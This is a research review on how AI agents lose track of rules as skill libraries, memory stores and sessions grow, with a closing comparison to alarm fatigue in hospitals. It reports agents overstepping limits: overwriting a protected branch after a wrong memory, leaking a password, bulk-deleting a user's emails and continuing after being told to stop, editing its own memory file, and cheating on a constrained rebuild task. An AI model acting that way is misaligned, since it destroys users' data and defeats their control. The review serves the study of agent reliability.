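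Partly following a skill may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues paired 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without skills. They combined compliance and boundary into one score, giving compliance 70% of the weight. Agents that scored below about 0.5 did worse on the task than they did without skills, and agents that scored higher did better. The researchers suggest that a low-scoring agent commits to the skill's tools or format and then fails to complete the procedure.

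### How many skills an agent can choose from

The same researchers installed libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code. Each library contained the right skill, and any others were chosen at random. With one skill installed, the models mostly opened it when they should. This is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.1's trigger rate of 32.4%, unless the main test used a larger library. Trigger rates fell mainly between 1 and 10 skills, especially for weaker models, and changed little between 10 and 30.

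In most of these failures, the agent opened no skill at all. It opened a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs, usually a skill with a broad description, such as "software-architecture". Making agents quicker to open skills would have a drawback, because they already open some they don't need. In a separate test, Han and colleagues gave six models 53 tasks that were related to a skill's subject but did not need its procedure. The models disagreed on nine of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill unnecessarily on seven of those.

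A library of 30 is small, and an earlier experiment found a much larger decline beyond that size. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lists of 5 to 200 artificial skills and asked them to name the right one for each request. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

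accuracy ≈ *α* / (1 + (*N* / *κ*)^*γ*),

where *N* is the number of skills, *α* is the accuracy with a small library, *κ* is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of *α*, and *γ* controls how steeply it falls. The fitted *κ* was 91.8 for GPT-4o mini and 83.5 for GPT-4o, with *γ* between 1.5 and 1.8.

The fitted curve for GPT-4o mini gives an accuracy of roughly 90% with 20 skills, 70% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. This decline is more gradual than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy is stable up to a critical number of skills and then drops sharply.

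Similar skills seem to account for most of the loss. In another test, Li started with clearly different skills and added ones with similar descriptions but different functions, such as computing an average instead of a sum. With 20 distinct skills, both models were always right. With ten distinct skills and one similar skill for each, accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower. With two similar ones for each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%.

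The way Li built the large libraries points to the same cause. The full set of 200 skills had 40 categories of five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its skills would score 20% with the full set, about what both models scored. With 100 skills drawn at random from the set, the same strategy would score about 39%, not far below the fitted 45%. The models may therefore have been good at finding the right kind of skill in a long list but poor at telling similar skills apart.

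The length of each skill's instructions had no clear effect on accuracy. Li added the instructions to the prompt in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens per skill, for libraries of up to 150 skills. With 150 skills, the longest version made the prompt about 40,000 tokens longer than the shortest did, but accuracy was about the same. This is evidence against attention dilution, at least for choosing an item from a list.

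Models chose more accurately when they first picked a group of related skills and then a skill within that group. With 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The groups in this test were much tidier than those in a real library, because Li had created the skills in sets of three near-synonyms.

The experiments by Han and Li measured different mistakes. Li's prompt required the model to name a skill, so it could only fail by naming the wrong one. In Han and colleagues' experiment, agents in Claude Code could also carry on without using any skill, and this was their usual mistake. Han and colleagues also filled their libraries at random, so few of the extra skills would have closely resembled the right one. Together, the results suggest that a library of distinct skills can grow from 10 to 30 with little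 harm, but that overlapping descriptions can cause errors even in a small library. Li's thresholds come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they probably don't apply to current models.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Performance fell substantially as agents went from having the right skills loaded for them, to deciding for themselves whether to load them, to finding them among irrelevant ones. In the harder conditions, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills, which in one case included none written for the task.

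### Short and exhaustive skills

A collection also grows when its documents get longer. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures whether skills help agents complete 87 tasks, across 18 combinations of model and harness. Carefully prepared skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Focused skills with at most three modules helped more than larger or exhaustive bundles.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports results from an earlier version of the benchmark with 86 tasks. Success rose by 18.6 percentage points with two or three modules and by 5.9 points with four or more. Detailed but focused skills raised success by 18.8 points, while comprehensive ones lowered it by 2.9 points. Skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points, typically where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting guidance.

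These figures measure task completion, not compliance with instructions, as do Gloaguen and colleagues' results on rule files. Tasks that need four modules may also be harder to begin with.

### The number of memories and what they contain

Agents accumulate memories as they work, and a new memory often makes an old one obsolete without removing it. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, varied the number of memories separately from their content. They used 50 travel-planning scenarios in which, for example, a traveller's budget changes and the agent has to use the new figure. A search program chose three stored memories for the model to read. One version matched words, and another matched meanings by comparing numerical representations of the text.

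Growth in the memory store alone had a limited effect on how often the agent adopted valid updates. As the store grew from 3 to 135 memories, the adoption rate went from 52% to 53% with word matching and from 50% to 38% with meaning matching. Both rates were lowest partway through, at 41% with word matching (48 memories) and 31% with meaning matching (90 memories). Each rate is uncertain by about 10 points.

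The content of the added memories mattered much more. In a second test, Ding and colleagues added eight memories of one of four kinds. Before the addition, DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted 84% of valid updates. Neutral memories resembled the others but did not affect the answer, and unrelated ones concerned other people or topics. Repeated history further supported the old preference, and conflicting memories gave a competing value for the same preference. The table separates failures to retrieve the right memory from failures to use it.

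| Eight memories added | Search method | Right memory retrieved | Update adopted if retrieved | Update adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Words | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| Unrelated | Words | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Repeated history | Words | 66% | 76% | 50% |
| Conflicting | Words | 34% | 100% | 34% |
| Neutral | Meaning | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| Unrelated | Meaning | 82% | 80% | 66% |
| Repeated history | Meaning | 48% | 79% | 38% |
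| Conflicting | Meaning | 54% | 74% | 40% |

With word matching, the model used the right memory whenever it received it, so conflicting memories did harm only by keeping that memory out of the three the model read. With meaning matching, the agent missed the right memory more often and used it less reliably when it was retrieved. Unrelated memories also lowered adoption by 18 points with this method.

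Ding and colleagues then let outdated values build up in scenarios from four other test collections until each store held 135 memories. Agents' rate of adopting updates fell by 72 to 94 points when they searched memories by matching words, but by only 4 to 12 points when they searched by meaning. A person who keeps every old version of a preference may therefore see many more errors or only a few more, depending on how the agent searches its memory.

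These results apply to agents that see a few retrieved memories at a time. An agent that reads its whole memory file can't miss a memory because a search failed to return it, but it has to work out which of several versions of a memory is current, much as models had to in Wang and Sun's test.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory systems over 50 sessions and tested some of the systems with newer models. In a system that searched the raw history, accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 points between the 8th and 50th sessions as similar facts accumulated. The drop was the same with GPT-4o mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, because a better model cannot use a memory that the search does not return.

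Using a newer model greatly reduced outdated answers when the model kept its own notes. GPT-4o mini gave an outdated value for 50% of the facts that had changed, while GPT-6 Luna did so for 6%. When the models used the raw history instead, the rates were 57% and 54%.

Most of these tests ask the model for the remembered fact directly, which makes the task easier. When Zhu and colleagues requested work that required a remembered fact without asking for it, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy was lower across the systems they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. The agent left a placeholder, omitted the detail or used a similar one, and only occasionally asked the user for it.

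### Harm from one wrong memory

A wrong memory can do serious harm even if the collection never grows. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, each with a stored record that mattered to the decision. They then made that record wrong and changed nothing else. The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly and safely fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. In the paper's example, a record wrongly lists a branch of the project as unprotected, and the agent overwrites the branch's history, which the project's policy forbids.

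The researchers chose tasks in which the record could change the outcome, so 42.7% does not estimate how often wrong memories cause unsafe actions in everyday use. Their audit of 100 real coding sessions shows that agents do sometimes rely on outdated facts in practice, with visible consequences. A model identified 60 possible cases, and 40 remained after Peng and colleagues checked the cited passages and their order.

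The wording of a false memory can affect whether an agent accepts it. In another part of the travel-planning study, Ding and colleagues added an invalid memory to stores of 24 memories. The agent adopted it in no more than 2% of cases when it was worded as a recent passing mention. When it was presented as a lasting update, adoption rose to 23% with word matching and 12% with meaning matching. Presenting it as an authoritative correction raised the rates slightly, to 26% and 14%.

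### Unsafe behavior as memory grows

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates ordinary memories, even if nobody has planted a false one. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another.

They first ran email assistants with and without memory on the same streams of messages. The assistants with memory produced more safety violations in total, but this comparison is only descriptive because the messages changed over time. In the emails of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the assistant without memory also accumulated violations as the messages became more sensitive.

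The controlled test changed only the memory. After every 200 messages, the researchers saved a copy of the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the reply was unsafe, the same model's reply without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something retrieved from memory.

The rate of such violations generally rose as memory accumulated. It reached roughly 30% to 50% on two artificial streams of messages for systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at around 10% to 20% for a system that kept only recent messages. The rate was lower on the Enron emails. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the messages, so it came mainly from what the memory contained.

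The size of these rates is doubtful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues based their main results on requests that had already led at least one system to a violation. They report the same trend, at lower rates, with randomly chosen requests. The judge model was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of replies, it attributed 161 violations to memory, and a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of them.

Part of the upward trend could come from the judge's errors. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every rate equally and so cannot create a trend, but the judge produced 112 false positives on replies written with memory and 35 on replies written without it. If having any memory makes false positives more common, having more memory might too.

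A second experiment replaced the judge with a program that searched each agent's output and files for a password. It tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that keep their memories in plain text files. Each agent had a stored note describing a routine, such as a health check, that would expose the password if the agent followed it carelessly. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records of other work.

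Exposures increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and agent tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 10% in OpenClaw but reached 30% in SecLaw. Those rates represent only two and six exposures out of 20 requests.

This is the most direct evidence that a larger memory can itself be harmful, because the dangerous note stayed the same while the harmless text around it grew. Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose that the extra text diluted the agent's attention to safety, and that frequent mentions of settings and services made handling passwords seem routine. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the added records were about settings and services. Repeating it with 20,000 tokens on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would show whether the amount of text alone can cause the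 effect.

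## How long inputs and long sessions weaken earlier instructions

Even an agent with only one rule can break it more often as a session goes on. The model has to pick out the rule from far more text and recognize, in the middle of other work, that it applies. The harness may also have deleted the rule while shortening the session's history.

### Finding a fact in a long text

Researchers first tested long inputs by placing a fact in a long text and asking the model for it (reviewed by Kutomanov). In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models answered best when the fact was near the beginning or end. RULER (2024) added harder tasks, such as finding several facts at once. Nearly all of the 17 models tested could find a single fact, but only half performed acceptably at 32,000 tokens, although their developers claimed that all of them supported that length.

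NoLiMa (2025) made the search harder by giving the question and the fact no words in common. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell on the same test from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000.

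Eliav's July study of long lists of rules also tested recall in newer models. The test text described 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Many entries shared details, such as the name of a discoverer, which made them easy to confuse. Eliav cut the text to six nominal lengths between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens and presented each in the same four formats as the lists of rules.

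Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered 98% to 100% of the recall questions correctly in every format. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 82% to 87% in three formats but only 38% in plain text. The plain-text version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain that result. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% depending on the format, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 93% and 100%. Both models accept a million tokens, so the advertised window was a poor guide to where recall would weaken. (Each score comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small differences mean little.)

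Many of the errors were refusals. In three quarters of its wrong answers on the longest Markdown text, Sonnet 5 replied that there was not enough information. Eliav also asked questions that contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star. Between the shortest text and the longest that each model read, refusals on these questions rose from 0% to 90% for Haiku, from 15% to 79% for Sonnet 5 and from almost none to 25% for Gemini. The models rarely agreed with the false statement and never invented a fact.

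Most rule files are far shorter than these texts, and a current model could almost certainly quote a rule if asked during a session of moderate length.

### Applying a rule that nobody mentions

In ordinary work, an agent has to recognise for itself that a rule applies. A user who writes "commit this change" doesn't mention the rule about running the tests or ask the agent to look for one. By contrast, the question "What is the name of the star in the Flasb system?" makes it clear that the model must look something up and includes a word to search for. NoLiMa is closer to ordinary work because the words in its questions don't match those in the relevant text, but it's still clear from the questions that the answer is somewhere in the text.

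In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following a constraint throughout a 50-turn conversation. They took constraints from real chats, such as using no pronouns or making every reply snarky. They kept only those that suited most tasks, that models did not follow by default, and that different judge models scored consistently. In each turn, a simulated user asked a new question about daily life without repeating the constraints.

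The researchers ran 1,400 conversations with each of 11 models. A reply counted as correct only if it satisfied every constraint in force at that point. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last, on average and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the test.

| Constraints | Average loss | Loss for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
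| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The first row comes closest to showing the effect of a longer session on a single rule, because the number of rules never changes. But when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, so they may have removed the rule itself for some models. Dropped turns can't explain the last row, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

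Some of the 63% loss arises because a reply could break only one constraint at the start but three at the end. But as soon as the third constraint arrived, at turn 11 or 21 depending on the version, accuracy also fell below that of conversations that had started with three. From then on, both kinds of conversation had the same number of constraints, and the models given them gradually had received two of theirs more recently. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models had trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. Models may also have treated a new constraint as a replacement for the old one.

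When the user actually replaced the constraint, every five or ten turns, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each replacement. So a long conversation did not stop models from following a rule they had just received. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, perhaps because the conversation still contained the old constraints and many replies that obeyed them.

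The judge model, GPT-oss-120B, accepted only 88% of answers written to satisfy a constraint. This makes the scores too low, especially with three constraints, but it should affect the first and last turns about equally. Most of the tested models were small or medium-sized open models, so the averages probably overstate the losses in today's best models.

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three models followed instructions scattered through a conversation. The models answered questions about images in chats of up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user added up to six lasting instructions, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. Programs checked the answers, and the share of instructions followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Most chats reached six instructions between turns 6 and 10, so the decline combines the effects of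 more instructions and a longer chat.

The researchers then repeated all the instructions at the end of the input and changed nothing else. Compliance rose by 22.3 points on average: from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating the instructions didn't make them easier to satisfy together, so Sonnet's earlier misses came almost entirely from failing to find or use instructions already in the chat. Gemini still missed about a quarter of them, which suggests it also had trouble carrying them out. People who wrote reference answers followed 94% of the instructions but took about ten minutes to rewrite each answer. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from a reminder.

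### Rules for distant parts of a long answer

A model's own output can also push an instruction far back in its context. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asked models for documents of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a floor-by-floor design for a skyscraper. Some instructions applied only to particular parts of the document, so the prompt might call for a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9 and a small garden on every tenth floor starting at floor 20. The model therefore had to include the gym after writing about 33 other floors.

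GPT-4o mini did best on the shorter documents, putting the required content in 33% of the specified places. Many models stopped early. Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the required parts of the shorter documents and 66% of the longer ones, and the share of all specified places where it put the required content fell from 27% to 22%.

Qwen2-72B's success rate at the specified places it reached rose from 30% on the shorter task to 34% on the longer one. This rate rose for all 11 models that attempted both lengths, so unfinished documents account for the lower scores on the longer task. Compliance can still fall within a document. Kutomanov reports that Wu and colleagues found departures from the instructions became noticeable after about 4,000 tokens and grew towards 16,000. A model that stops early writes only the easier opening parts, which could raise its success rate.

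These models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones write much longer answers. But McMillan saw a similar decline as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more functions within a coding session.

### How compaction deletes a rule

The rule stayed in the context in all of these tests except some of the *SEQUOR* conversations, but compaction can remove it. Suppose a developer begins a session by typing "don't touch the payments folder". After each turn, the harness checks how many tokens the session has used. When the total nears a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, the harness prompts the model to summarize its work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

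Compaction replaces the developer's original message with a summary. If the summary leaves out a restriction from that message, the model continues the task without it. The next compaction summarizes the first summary, so the restriction stays lost unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

When a model neglects a rule that is still in its context, telling it to check its rules may be enough, but this won't help if compaction has deleted the rule.

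The risk that compaction weakens a rule depends on where the rule is stored. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company policies in different places and then compacted the session. Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry, but did not increase them when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Claude Code's main rule file is safer than a user's message or a memory entry because the harness restores it after compaction.

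### An inbox and its reconstruction

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research (Fortune, 2026). Yue asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Yue later wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

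The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer it was working on. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later edited its own memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It deleted emails in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the restriction.

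Repeating the restriction right after compaction still left 13 sessions with deletions, down from 30, so losing the rule was not the only problem. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

Chen's experiments separate the effect of losing a rule from the effect of session length more directly. None of seven models broke the policy while it was in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received a policy. Chen then edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the policy in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted the policy and in none when Chen restored it. GLM-5.1 also never broke the policy in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to rule out an effect of length in long sessions.

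How often an agent broke the policy depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke it in 7% of sessions when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%. Compaction weakened arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, far more than norms that models follow without instructions, such as refusing to disclose personal data.

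### How often summaries leave rules out

Estimates of how many constraints survive summarization vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into transcripts of about 100,000 tokens and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. Marking a constraint as important helped somewhat, but it still wasn't likely to survive. Many of the transcripts were separate conversations joined together, so a summarizer could reasonably have assumed that a constraint from the first conversation no longer applied. Most of the summarizers were also small open models.

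Summaries of shorter transcripts preserved constraints much better. With 10,000 tokens of agent work, the best summarizers kept about 90% of the constraints. Summaries were about the same length however long the transcript was, so longer sessions had to fit more material into the same space. Giving many rules in conversation might crowd the summary further, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of different rules.

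Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models doing real work. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The harness explicitly prompted for summaries that preserved constraints, but the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93.

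Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never left out all three. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Part of the rise in omissions across successive summaries may therefore reflect which models compacted most often. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

Task scores showed little sign of these losses. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly changed with how early the harness compacted the session. An agent can reread its code to see what it has built, but the code doesn't record that the agent was told not to use the internet.

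Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, far more than in Wang and colleagues' test. The summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

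## How people respond when alarms and reminders multiply

People also work under growing numbers of alarms and reminders, and hospitals have recorded how staff respond to millions of them. A heart monitor sounds an alarm when a reading leaves its set range, and a record system displays a reminder when a patient is due for a vaccine. These alerts reach staff at the moment they apply, unlike a written workplace rule, which people have to remember.

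Alarm fatigue is a weakened response to alarms among people who receive many of them. They may respond slowly, silence an alarm without checking the patient, or stop noticing alarms. In a case reported in the news in 2010, a hospital patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recount the case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* and write that alarm fatigue occurs when clinicians are "desensitized by numerous alarms". That definition assumes the cause is desensitization, but at least three causes could produce the same behavior.

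### Three explanations

One explanation is overload, which means people receive more signals than they have the time or attention to process. If a nurse's three patients all set off alarms at once, two of them have to wait, even if the nurse takes every alarm seriously.

Another is desensitisation, or habituation, in which a person responds less to a signal after meeting it many times. This can happen even if the signals are few and always correct. Signs of it are that the response partly returns after a rest and that a change in the signal's appearance or sound attracts attention again.

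People may also discount signals that are usually wrong, which can be reasonable. Suppose a monitor sounds 100 times in a shift and 10 of the alarms are real. A nurse who checks every alarm makes 90 wasted trips to catch 10 real problems. If the nurse knows nothing else about the alarms, checking them is worthwhile only if missing a real problem is more than nine times as bad as a wasted trip. A possible cardiac arrest easily meets that standard, but a brief dip in a reading that usually corrects itself may not. If the monitor produces another 100 false alarms per shift, the threshold rises from nine times as bad to nineteen. The nurse then has a good reason to ignore more alarms, even with plenty of time and full attention.

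Discounting alarms can also lead people to miss real problems. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes a habit called probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as they expect it to be right. If 10 of 100 alarms are real, a nurse who answers 10 at random will catch only one real problem on average. To catch more without answering more alarms, the nurse needs some way to tell which ones are likely to be real.

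Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Removing signals of any kind should relieve overload, while changing how a signal looks should help with desensitisation. If people are discounting the alarms, the hospital needs to remove the false ones in particular.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital alarms can be about as unreliable as the monitor in this example. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

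A single patient, whose weak heart signal confused the monitor, produced 45% of the alarms in the study. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood, were false 32% of the time, compared with 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who knew this could reasonably treat the two very differently.

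Even a correct alarm may not require action. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds or more that would warrant drug treatment. Many alarms also end before anyone could respond. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Staff there could easily learn to wait to see whether an alarm stopped.

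Some of the noise in San Francisco came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate just above the alarm limit of 130 beats per minute, which together set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days. Raising the limit to 150 and silencing the irregular-heartbeat alarm would have prevented most of the noise.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not. The researchers filmed 36 nurses as they cared for 40 patients in a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward were actionable, meaning that they led to treatment or a consultation, or should have.

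The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. The table gives the times in minutes, including estimates from a statistical model.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled time | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled time | Ward, observed median | Ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
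|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled response times roughly double or triple from the top row to the bottom, but the ward's observed times change less uniformly. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, ward nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest periods, but took almost an hour to answer three quarters of them. They may have been choosing which alarms could wait, although the bottom row includes only 58 ward alarms and 27 from intensive care.

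The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, so it doesn't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delays. If they did, discounting would explain the delays just as well as desensitisation, because the nurse had just spent two hours learning that this child's alarms rarely mattered. The hospital's system also made serious alarms hard to pick out, because it texted the nurse only the room number and the word "monitor".

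Delays may be much smaller when staff can tell how serious an alarm is. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. At the rates they estimated, 48 more alarms per hour would delay the response to a low-severity alarm by about 10 seconds and to a high-severity one by less than half a second. These staff seem to have kept confirming the most serious alarms quickly even when there were many alarms, though confirming an alarm is not the same as attending to the patient.

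### What override rates measure

Record systems also display written alerts, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found override rates of 49% to 96%. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) write in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that override rates for drug-interaction alerts consistently exceed 90%.

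Many overrides are correct, so these rates do not measure how often doctors make mistakes. Doctors often know things that are missing from the record. If a patient has already had a flu vaccine elsewhere, the doctor is right to dismiss the reminder, but the system still logs an override.

A better measure is how often clinicians override an alert they should have followed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which experts reviewed overridden interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This suggests that minor alerts can lead clinicians to override important ones. But the review that reported the range of 49% to 96% found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the override rate, and neither did a later study by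 Bryant and colleagues.

### Overload and desensitisation in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tested overload against desensitisation using the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received 1,266,325 clinical reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested orders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

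If overload was the problem, clinicians should have accepted reminders less often when they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative reminders. The results partly matched this prediction. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, which would reduce a rate of 20% to 14%. The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit. At these rates, a clinician would accept an average of 0.60 reminders per visit when given three and 0.56 when given four. Adding a reminder would therefore not increase the number accepted, as expected if clinicians had time for only a fixed amount of extra work per visit.

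The number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. But those totals mainly reflect how much someone worked for the organisation, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed during a visit as a full-time one. Ancker and colleagues did not measure time pressure directly.

Clinicians also accepted reminders less often when more of them were repeats. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. For every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, acceptance was 10% lower.

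Part of this association could arise without any change in how clinicians treated new reminders. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. A clinician who receives more repeats therefore sees more reminders they have already rejected, often for a reason that still holds. But even if clinicians had never accepted a repeat, this would lower the overall acceptance rate by only about 7% for each 5-point increase in the share of repeats. The remaining difference suggests that repeats also weakened responses to other reminders, but it is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from 5% to 14%.

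All of these results come from comparing clinicians in ordinary practice, not from an experiment. Clinicians who receive many reminders may have sicker patients, and the available adjustment for illness was imperfect. In one result, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload predicts. Ancker and colleagues suspect that these clinicians' patients differed in some unmeasured way, such as taking many drugs. A similar hidden difference could have affected the results that do fit overload.

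To test desensitisation, the researchers followed six reminders introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only one reminder showed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. This is evidence against desensitisation to a particular reminder. But the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been desensitised to reminders in general.

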